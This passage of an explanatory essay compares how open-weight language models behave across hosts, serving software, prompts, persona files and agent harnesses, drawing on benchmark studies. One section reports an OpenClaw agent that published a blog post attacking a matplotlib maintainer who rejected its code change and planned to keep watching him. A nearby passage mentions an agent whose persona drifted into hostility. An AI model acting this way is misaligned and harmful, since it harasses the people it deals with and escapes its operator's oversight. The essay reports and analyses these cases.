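R1's refusals date from early 2025 and may not carry over to the Chinese models people use now. For the broadest recent survey, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive questions in 13 languages, from 12 locations, and ran some of the models locally. They found that moderation varies substantially with the user's location. A downloaded model can't react to the user's location unless its prompt includes some sign of it, so at least that part of a hosted model's moderation should disappear on a private machine. Language could still affect the model's replies, as it did with R1.

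The evidence on personality is limited. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues gave psychological questionnaires in Russian to models including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Max. The answers showed less hostility through the API than in the apps. But 15 volunteers collected the app results using their own accounts and the apps' memory features, so earlier conversations may have influenced the answers.

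The best measurement of a current Chinese model by more than one route is therefore the rate at which DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes both sides, which was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the app. Nobody seems to have put the same questions to the app, the API and a downloaded copy of a current Chinese model. This would be fairly easy with V4, because DeepSeek has published the weights and examples of app-style prompts. A researcher could run the downloaded model once with a bare prompt and once with the app's identity line, date and other additions. If the second run brought the rate down towards 43%, the prompt would be responsible. If both runs stayed near 82%, the cause would have to be something else DeepSeek does in the app, such as running a different version of the model.

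## Whether the same weights behave alike on different hosts and software

With open weights, researchers can run one model in several programs, or send the same questions to several hosts, and compare the results. The training view and the prompt view both predict almost no difference unless something has gone wrong. Something quite often does go wrong, and researchers have traced many of the largest differences to ordinary technical faults.

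### A template fault in Kimi K2

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a developer ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 0905 on vLLM and sent it 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own API had answered the same requests with 1,286 valid tool requests. The vLLM copy produced 218.

The developer found three faults:

- **A missing marker.** The string ended after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the template options that the model's code declared by name, and the option that adds this marker wasn't among them.
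- **A badly converted message.** vLLM turned empty messages into a small data structure. The template then copied that structure into the string, brackets included.
- **A strict parser.** Kimi expects identifiers such as "functions.search:2" for its tool requests. If the conversation contained identifiers in another system's format, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote "search:2", and vLLM's parser then threw away an otherwise valid request.

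After Moonshot corrected the template, the model made 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid. Some of the invalid calls named a tool that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's API has a component called the Enforcer that stops the model from generating the name of an unavailable tool. The API also corrects old identifiers before they reach the model. So the official API's perfect score depends partly on software that doesn't come with the weights.

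### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

Those 4,000 requests come from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which the company built after users complained about Kimi K2's tool use. Moonshot had found large differences between hosts and thought customers who chose by price and speed might miss them.

The test makes two measurements. The first is whether a host's copy requests tools on the same occasions as the official API. Let $TP$ be the number of cases where both request a tool, $FP$ the number where only the host does, and $FN$ the number where only the official API does. The similarity score is

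$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The second is the share of the host's tool requests that have a valid format.

Even the official API doesn't agree with itself perfectly, because sampling is random. When Moonshot AI reran it, the similarity score averaged 84% for K2 0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking, a later model that reasons first. It therefore set the pass marks at 80% and 73%. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

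| Host or software | K2 0905: valid format | K2 0905: similarity | K2 Thinking: valid format | K2 Thinking: similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot AI | 100% | reference | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 100% | pass | 100% | pass |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | pass | 99.0% | pass |
| NovitaAI | 100% | pass | 96.5% | 72.2% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | pass | 86.9% | pass |
| Chutes | 96.7% | pass | 83.1% | 68.1% |
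| vLLM | 76.0% | pass | 87.2% | pass |
| SGLang | 73.1% | pass | 95.5% | pass |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | pass | 95.7% | pass |
| Together | 72.0% | pass | 84.6% | pass |
| Groq | 100% | 69.5% | not listed | not listed |
| Nebius | 84.5% | 50.6% | not listed | not listed |

NovitaAI's 72.2% is so close to the pass mark that it is weak evidence of a fault. Nebius's 50.6% is much stronger evidence, since its copy requested tools only half as often as the official API. Chutes's copy of K2 Thinking requested them nearly twice as often. AtlasCloud and Together scored almost the same as SGLang on K2 0905, so they were probably running ordinary open-source software without anything like the Enforcer. DeepInfra's scores show that a host's good result with one model does little to predict its result with the next.

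Moonshot has a financial interest in these results because it sells the API that serves as the reference. Its newsletter, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), recommends that API. But Moonshot has published the test program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes the results can run the comparison itself.

In April 2026 the company released a broader set of tests along with Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had kept reporting odd benchmark scores, many of which came from the wrong sampling settings. The company made its API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when reasoning is on. It then noticed a large gap between its own API and another host's on one benchmark, and found similar gaps at many hosts. The new suite has six parts:

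1. A check that the host enforces the required settings, which it must pass before the other tests.
2. A five-minute test of reading text in images.
3. A harder test with varied images, to check how the host prepares them for the model.
4. A maths exam with very long answers, which can reveal memory bugs and damage from quantization that short tests miss.
5. The tool-request test described above.
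6. A full coding task for an agent, which Moonshot has not published because it needs a special environment.

The whole suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few customers will run it to choose a host.

### Ignored settings and hidden defaults

A host can have a correct copy of the weights and still ignore what the customer asks for. In August 2025 a testing firm ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a 30-question maths exam, 32 times at each of eleven hosts, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, lists scores of 93.3% at six hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI.

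A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Microsoft updated the software, and by 20 August Azure also scored 93.3%, closing a gap of four questions out of 30. Groq went from 86.7% to 93.3% in the same period, while Amazon fell from 83.3% to 80.0% without explanation. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models and advertises that they keep their original accuracy. As Willison suggests, the compression probably explains its score.

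Hosts were still making similar mistakes a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm behind that test, now compares hosts' accuracy with a reference result for each model. Hosts that score below the reference generally produce fewer tokens per task, and the worst produce about half as many. The firm points to reduced reasoning effort and limits on output length.

Hosts may also limit how much text the model can read at once, so a long request may fail at one host and work at another. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that, for hosted open-weight models in late 2025, these limits varied more between hosts than listed prices did. They didn't test whether any host silently cut requests short or whether answers got worse.

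The default settings of the software affect people who run a model themselves. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models in five serving programs, and in Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference. They used the same GPU and 16-bit precision throughout, applied the chat template themselves, and set the temperature to zero. The largest gap was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on a set of school maths problems. It scored 78.5% in the reference and within 0.3 points of that in vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, but 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home.

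Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker and applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. The researchers had requested neither. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. Switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7 points, presumably because a worked solution has to repeat its numbers. The two gains add up to more than the original 16.6-point gap, so the effects must overlap. Qwen3 4B, whose template has no start-of-text marker, varied by only 0.4 points on the same problems.

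Readers of a published benchmark score usually can't check for such faults. Pape and colleagues looked at 2,257 papers that ran open-weight models and released no code, and found that only 36% named the serving software.

### Rounding and repeated answers

Small differences remain even when the string and every setting match. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Serving programs add numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding error can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then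 differ.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. In Pape and colleagues' experiments, individual numerical features of the software changed scores on a 198-question science test by up to 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions, but no feature consistently raised or lowered them.

Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested eight models through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of many hosts. The models performed a real research task, labelling the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. Each model labelled every sentence 100 times at a temperature of zero. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label every time, a strict standard because one different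 label in 100 counts as a failure. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts, so choosing one host would not have removed it. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels were identical every time.

### Five serving programs compared

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, tried to separate the software's effect from those of random sampling and default settings. They ran three models of about a billion weights in five programs, on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, from the most direct program at a temperature of zero, after they put all the scores on one scale.

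| Model | Hugging Face pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

LangChain used the same weights and arithmetic as the baseline, so its 4.9-point effect on Llama must come from how it prepared the prompt. The researchers attribute vLLM's effect on Qwen mainly to its different numerical code. Ollama used both a converted copy of the weights and its own prompt handling, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

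The variation between programs was 2.6 times as large when Masoudian and colleagues left every setting at its default. They conclude that the software itself accounts for about 39% of the variance a user would see between programs, and that sampling and default settings account for the rest. Some of those defaults are impractical. vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and the Hugging Face programs after 20, while Ollama had no limit.

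This also weakens the finding that factual benchmarks are more sensitive than social-bias ones. With default settings, factual scores moved by an average of 4.2 points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen. When every program could generate up to 256 tokens, those averages fell to 0.4 and 0.8, while Llama's stayed high. At a temperature of zero, Llama's and Gemma's scores changed more on the bias benchmarks than on the factual ones.

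### Checking a host from outside

Customers who suspect a host of using lower precision can compare its answers with a copy they trust. Karvonen and colleagues do this one token at a time. They send the host a prompt at a temperature of zero, then run its answer through their own copy and record the score $z_i$ that each possible token received. If the host chose token $t$, the difference is

$$\delta(t) = \max_i z_i - z_t$$

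This is zero when both copies rank the same token highest, and larger when the trusted copy scores a different token much higher. Its average over many tokens measures how far the host departs from the trusted copy.

In November 2025 the researchers used 2,000 prompts to audit five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they measured their own copies at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and one that stored intermediate results in 8 bits. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit copy and SiliconFlow's to those of the 8-bit copy, matching the precision each host advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more.

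Karvonen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older Llama chat template with an older system prompt. This probably explains much of the difference at those two hosts, though the researchers didn't separate it from other causes. They also warn that a high score means the host runs a different setup, not necessarily a worse one, so the scores alone don't show that any of those three hosts secretly used a cheaper version.

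### One effect at three precisions

Earlier research cited by Masoudian and colleagues found that quantizing models to eight or four bits lowered their accuracy by 2 to 8 points. An average like this can hide changes in particular kinds of behaviour. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested one such behaviour, a model's tendency to use its knowledge of later events when a task is set in the past.

The model receives a month's economic figures and writes eight predictions, each with a direction. Let $G$ be the share of pessimistic predictions for 11 crisis months minus the share for 36 calm months. Jia calculated it once with the date in the prompt and once with the date hidden:

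$$E = G_{\text{date}} - G_{\text{hidden}}$$

A large $E$ means that the date itself, such as September 2008, makes the model more pessimistic. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Precision | Effect $E$, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit (reference) | 19.3 | 10.8 to 28.5 |
| 4-bit | 17.2 | 6.6 to 28.0 |
| 16-bit, two runs combined | 5.6 | −2.3 to 13.4 |

The intervals for the 8-bit and 4-bit versions exclude zero, so there is good evidence that the date affects both. The 16-bit interval includes zero, so the date may have no effect on that version, or it may have an effect of up to about 13 points. This alone doesn't show that the versions differ. For that we need an interval for the difference between them, which we can estimate from the widths of the published intervals. They imply standard errors of about 4.5 points for the 8-bit result and 4.0 for the 16-bit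 result:

$$19.3 - 5.6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{4.5^2 + 4.0^2} \approx 13.7 \pm 11.8$$

The 8-bit and 16-bit versions therefore probably differ, by between 2 and 26 points. This calculation is rough because it treats the results as independent, although they use the same months. The difference between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions is about 11.6 ± 13.3 points, a range that includes zero. The 8-bit and 4-bit results look alike, but the true difference could still be more than ten points in either direction.

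The results also don't show that lower precision steadily strengthens the effect. Jia found that nearly all the change came from prompts without a date, where the 16-bit model was already somewhat more pessimistic about crisis months. The two 16-bit runs also differed a lot from each other. He calls this evidence borderline and concludes only that anyone who measures a behaviour like this should state the precision.

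### Competence and character

Nearly all of these tests measure competence, such as whether an answer is right or a tool request is valid. Azure ignored a setting, which made gpt-oss worse at maths, but maths scores don't measure whether the model also became ruder or more flattering.

There is much less evidence about character. At a temperature of zero, Llama 3.2 1B's scores on the social-bias benchmarks differed by an average of 3.7 points between programs. Pape and colleagues found that the serving program changed one 7-billion-weight model's vulnerability to harmful requests by 8.9 points. Ollama's defaults may be part of the reason, since they also greatly reduced the same model's accuracy. The manifesto study tested how models classify other people's politics, not what the models' own politics are. None of these researchers measured warmth, flattery or how well a persona lasts in a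 long conversation, the traits that differed between the apps and APIs of closed models.

A faulty chat template seems more likely than rounding to change a model's character. Without the marker that opened its turn, Kimi K2 often stopped replying as an assistant. A milder fault, such as the older system prompt at Cerebras and DeepInfra, could change an assistant's manner without anyone noticing, because the answers would still look normal.

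## How far a written prompt changes a model

Two people who run the same weights in the same serving software can still change what the model does, mainly by changing the text they give it. On the prompt view, a new system prompt can give a model a different character. On the training view, much of the model's default manner will show through. Experiments that vary both the prompt and the model suggest that each view is right about some behaviours.

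### Originality and quantity

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of things to do with a plastic bottle, a standard kind of creativity test. They worded the request in ten ways. One was the plain instruction, five added something meant to help, such as an example or a creative persona, and four made small changes, such as adding typos. Each model answered each version 100 times, and an automatic scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5.

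Answers can differ because of the model, the prompt or chance. A variance decomposition estimates how much each contributes. For run $r$ of model $m$ with prompt $p$, it treats the score as a sum:

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average score, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ usually scores above or below it, and $\beta_p$ is the same for prompt $p$. The term $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ is how unusually well or badly the prompt suits that model, and $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is the chance variation between reruns.

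Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the overall average is 3.0, one model averages 3.4 and one prompt averages 3.3. We would expect the two together to average 3.7. If they actually average 3.9, the extra 0.2 belongs to the pairing, and if a single run then scores 3.8, the missing 0.1 is chance. The variance of each term, as a share of the total, gives this table:

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
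| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Pairing of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Variance is squared, so square roots better show the size of each effect. The prompt's typical effect on originality was almost twice that of chance ($\sqrt{36.4/10.6} \approx 1.9$). Its typical effect on the number of ideas was only about a third that of chance ($\sqrt{4.2/33.7} \approx 0.35$), so someone who tries a new prompt once and gets a longer list has learned very little about the prompt.

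These shares come from ten prompts and twelve models, and a different selection would give different shares. None of the prompts mentioned how many ideas to produce. Asking for exactly ten would surely have changed the number, so the 4% only means that instructions about other things hardly affected it. The test also used only one object.

The model's share probably includes some software effects. Haase and colleagues kept every vendor's default settings and ran the open-weight models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, in Ollama. In the tests by Pape and colleagues, Ollama's hidden defaults greatly lowered another model's maths score.

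Even so, some differences between models look like results of training. Gemini 3 Pro's ideas were the most original, with an average score of 4.06, but it produced the fewest, about 14 per answer. The version of Qwen 3 235B that reasons before answering gave 30 ideas on average, compared with 48 from the ordinary version, but its ideas were slightly more original.

### Changes in wording that shouldn't matter

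A prompt can also change a model's answers without its author intending it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions in ways that shouldn't change the right answer. It added typing errors, put extra spaces or symbols around the prompt, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or paraphrased the question. A judge model and human experts found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the crucial information.

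The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The Qwen and Llama models have open weights.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
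| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and then took the worst result in each group, so chance makes these figures somewhat too high, but the differences between columns are still informative. Paraphrasing harmed almost no model except GPT-5. Extra characters, such as quotation marks or blank lines, harmed the small open-weight models a lot. This matters to anyone who assembles the model's input themselves, because a stray line break in their script may reduce accuracy more than a badly chosen persona.

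The column for added context is consistent with the persona tests by Oh and colleagues. In both, Llama 3.1 8B was much more sensitive than Qwen 3 8B, and the gap between the two families' larger models was small.

Wording can also change which model looks best. A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. To measure how much of a model's inconsistency comes from wording, Romanou and colleagues recorded whether each answer was correct, $Y$, and split the variance in two:

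$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ comes from some questions being harder than others, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ comes from the model answering the same question correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. If a benchmark has two questions, and a model always answers one correctly and answers the other correctly under half of the wordings, then $V_{\text{item}}$ is 0.0625 and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.125. Wording then accounts for two thirds of the variance, although the model is right three quarters of the time.

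For some real models, the share attributed to wording reached about half. That figure is an upper limit, because some answers would have changed on a rerun with the same wording.

### Giving the model an expert role

People often tell a model to answer as a doctor or a senior engineer. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected such requests from real conversations and made two versions of each, one with the role and one without. Both versions contained the same checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a forbidden keyword. Another model then played the user, extending each conversation to between three and five turns.

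A program checked whether the answers met the constraints. A judge model scored everything else, using the same checklists for both versions. The table shows how much the role changed each score, in percentage points of its scale, for six of the eight models. The two Qwen models not shown had results similar to those of the other Qwen models.

| Model | Open weights | Following constraints | Expert depth | Complete, usable output | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
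| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | −24.5 | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | −29.3 | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 |

The most reliable result is that adding a role made the models follow constraints less well. A program measured this effect, and it appeared in all eight models. Expert depth increased greatly in the Qwen models of every size, but hardly at all in Llama and not at all in Claude. Adding a role therefore made Claude worse at following constraints without giving its answers more expert depth.

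Ji and colleagues think a role can conflict with explicit constraints. Their example is a request for a short, comma-free guideline on treating heart failure. Without a role, the model followed the formatting rules but gave generic advice. Given the role of a cardiologist, it gave more expert advice but broke the rules and invented a reference. Presumably it imitated typical guidelines by cardiologists, which contain commas.

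They also conclude that roles make models add more unsupported details, such as citations and statistics. The evidence is weak, because the average changes were all under 2.5 points and two of the eight models did slightly better with a role.

A role seems to affect how a model approaches a task more than its factual accuracy. Ji and colleagues review earlier tests in which expert roles had small and unpredictable effects on benchmark accuracy. In their own study, the judge model rated the Qwen models' factual claims 6 to 9 points higher with a role, but it may have given some credit for sounding like an expert. If a program will read the output and needs an exact format, leaving the role out is probably best unless tests show that it helps.

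### SOUL.md and AGENTS.md

An agent's user can put a persona in a file that the harness adds to every session. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people run on their own machines or rented servers, made this popular in early 2026. It connects a model to messaging apps, a browser and the computer's files, and can start work on a schedule. The model may be open-weight, but it is often a closed one that OpenClaw reaches through an API.

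*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes how OpenClaw builds an agent's identity from text files in a folder. SOUL.md contains the agent's personality, values, and limits. AGENTS.md contains its working rules, and other files contain its name, notes on its tools, facts about the user, and periodic tasks.

The default SOUL.md begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It instructs the agent to have opinions, avoid filler phrases, try to solve problems before asking for help, and ask before acting externally when in doubt. The default AGENTS.md instructs the agent which files to read at the start of a session and how to keep notes. It requires permission for some actions, including sending emails and posting publicly.

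The rules in SOUL.md are only text that the model reads. OpenClaw also has a separate control that can hold risky actions until a person approves them, and it works whatever the file contains.

### Thirteen agents on a social network

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents. A timer started each agent about every 20 minutes, which gave roughly 400 sessions per agent. One agent had the default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the other twelve differed from it in only one way: four in SOUL.md, four in the model, and four in AGENTS.md.

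The four personalities were Oracle (which speaks rarely and cryptically), Explainer, Contrarian and Mirror (which adopts the tone of whoever it talks to). The table shows the range of results in each group, and every range includes the default agent. Contradictions are phrases such as "I disagree" or "but", counted per sentence.

| What varied | Average words per post or comment | Questions | Contradictions | Communities joined in |
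| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOUL.md | 9 to 261 | 0% to 23% | 3% to 33% | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 92 to 216 | 0% to 8% | 11% to 20% | 1 to 8 |
| AGENTS.md | 66 to 93 | 5% to 19% | 5% to 11% | 4 to 11 |

The abstract calls personality "the dominant behavioral lever", but the paper later says that no layer dominates everything, which fits the evidence better.

The range in length depends heavily on two extreme files. Oracle, whose file says that one precise sentence beats a paragraph, averaged 9 words. Explainer, whose file says that every idea deserves full unpacking, averaged 261. Without Oracle, the longest average in the group is 3.1 times the shortest, compared with 2.3 times when only the model varied. Without Explainer as well, the ratio falls to 1.4. The experiment therefore shows that a file can change length greatly when it more or less specifies the length, but not that SOUL.md files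 in general matter more than models do.

The same applies to style. Oracle's file forbids questions, and Oracle asked none, but GPT-5.4 also asked none with the default file, which has no such rule. The count of contradictions also measures surface wording, since "but" often has nothing to do with disagreement. Contrarian's score is still convincing because it is three times the default agent's and matches the instructions in its file.

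With identical files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed in one community, while Claude Opus 4.7 took part in five and Qwen 3.6 Plus in six. That range is as wide as the one for AGENTS.md, which contradicts Wilson and colleagues' summary that the choice of model had little effect on how many communities an agent took part in.

One agent, Ghost, did almost the opposite of what it was instructed to do. Its instructions in AGENTS.md were to prefer short replies and to think carefully before joining new communities, but it wrote the longest posts and comments in its group and took part in eleven communities, more than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that it formed no habits because it was also instructed to keep no memory. The mismatch could also be due to chance or to vague instructions, since "careful consideration" is much harder to follow than a ban on questions.

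The experiment can't settle this, because it had only one agent for each set of files. Hundreds of posts give a good estimate of how one agent behaved that week, but not of how much two agents with identical files would have differed after joining different discussions.

The instruction that started each session also told the default agent and the four personality agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", but told the four model agents only to engage with the platform. Repeating that reminder every 20 minutes probably made the personality files more effective. The difference in instructions also means that Gemini differed from the other models in more than its weights.

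The results partly support the prompt view's prediction that one model with two personas should vary more than two models with the same persona. Gemini's average length varied more across SOUL.md files than average length varied across models using the default file. But the default file describes only a mild persona, so it restricts each model's own habits less than a stronger one would. A fairer test would give each of the four personality files to several models, including downloaded ones, since the personality agents here all ran on a closed model.

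### Whether a prompted character lasts

A persona that works in the first reply may fade as other text fills the context, but the evidence on this is thin. Ji and colleagues tested eight models, but only in five-turn conversations. Assigning a role made six of the models 2 to 8 points better at keeping to earlier commitments about the task, made no difference to Claude, and made Llama 5 points worse. The test measured how well models kept to the task, which isn't the same as staying in character.

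Most tests of longer conversations have studied the default assistant. Lu and colleagues found that open-weight models drifted from their default within fifteen turns when the subject was therapy or AI consciousness. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o's extra caution in the app had disappeared by about the fifteenth turn. If a hidden instruction caused that caution, a user's own persona prompt might wear off similarly.

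The Moltbook experiment lasted much longer, but Wilson and colleagues averaged each agent's behaviour over the whole week, so an agent that kept its character throughout could have the same average as one that began strongly and faded. They recorded the time of every post, so they could have compared the first day with the last. Even if they had found no change, we couldn't infer much about ordinary chats, where the model isn't reminded of its persona every 20 minutes as these agents were.

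An agent can also rewrite its own persona file. OpenClaw allows this unless the user prevents it, as Wilson and colleagues did. They cite a February 2026 case in which they say an agent's personality drifted until the agent became hostile, but the details are less clear than their description suggests.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to speed up some of matplotlib's code. The agent's blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes how the agent replaced 52 uses of one function with faster alternatives, which at first broke the automatic tests.

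Shambaugh rejected the change. As he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In another post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it listed its next steps, including watching whether "Scott responds or doubles down" and recording future incidents to argue for the rights of AI contributors. It later published an apology.

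The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously some days later, and Shambaugh reprints much of their account. They said they had set up the agent as a social experiment, told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and asked it to blog often about its work. Their messages to it were usually five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared.

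They also published the agent's SOUL.md, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, to "call things out" and to champion free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down", the file told the agent not to let humans or AI bully or intimidate it. The file also included the instruction "Don't be an asshole", which the agent didn't follow, and contained no instruction to attack anyone.

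Rathbun's file also had no rule to be careful with anything public or to ask when in doubt. Both rules are in the default that Wilson and colleagues reprint, though that default comes from a version released two months later. Even if Rathbun's AGENTS.md included such rules, the operator had told the agent to respond without asking.

An agent with this file might plausibly write an angry post after a rejection, but that doesn't establish that the file caused the post. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, gives 75% odds that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. These odds are one person's judgement, based on evidence such as the speed and style of the posts and 59 hours of continuous activity.

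The public doesn't know which model wrote the post. The operator switched between models from several companies, and the AI Incident Database lists the model as unknown. So we can't tell whether the file would have had the same effect on a different model, or whether the same model would have written the post with a milder file. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked through their websites. He doesn't report testing this, and a model might not classify a request for a strongly worded reply to unfair treatment as harassment.

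It is also unclear who wrote the file. Its spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote some lines, while others read like a model's writing. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added or edited others. Personality drift is therefore a plausible explanation, but he doesn't claim to have documented it.

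Logs from the operator's machine could help explain what the model did, but the operator hasn't released them. OpenClaw saves conversations, tool requests and whatever reasoning the vendor's API returns, but it doesn't permanently store the exact text the model received. Gruber and Hilgert also point out that a model may act differently when given the same input twice, so even a complete record of the inputs can't guarantee a single explanation.

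A better test would replay the rejection many times in several models, using Rathbun's SOUL.md in some runs and the default one in others. If the attacks appeared mainly with Rathbun's file, that would be good evidence that the file mattered.

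## Whether a different harness changes how well an agent works

A persona file is only one part of what a harness gives a model. Two studies from October 2026 kept the model fixed and changed the whole harness, and their findings seem to disagree. One found that switching harnesses usually changes the results about as much as rerunning the same harness. The other found that switching harnesses can change which of two leading models does better.

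### Three harnesses with repeated runs

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and never shortens the history. The other two, Claude Code and its open-source alternative OpenCode, add tools for reading and editing files, long system prompts, and automatic summaries of long histories.

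Most earlier comparisons ran each pairing of model and harness once, so they couldn't separate the harness's effect from chance. Liu and Han added reruns, and the table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each model solved in each run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
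| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

No harness leads consistently. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differ by more than 1.5 percentage points. Liu and Han also ran four of the models on the other 447 usable tasks, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval of −0.9 to 1.2.

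Liu and Han also counted flips, which are tasks solved in one run and failed in another. On the hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness and 26% for a change of model. The harness could still have an effect despite the equal rates, because flips from a rerun should go both ways, while a better harness would flip more tasks in its favour. So they checked whether the same harness did better on a task in both runs. In 12 cases, only one of two harnesses solved the task in each run. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven, about what chance would produce.

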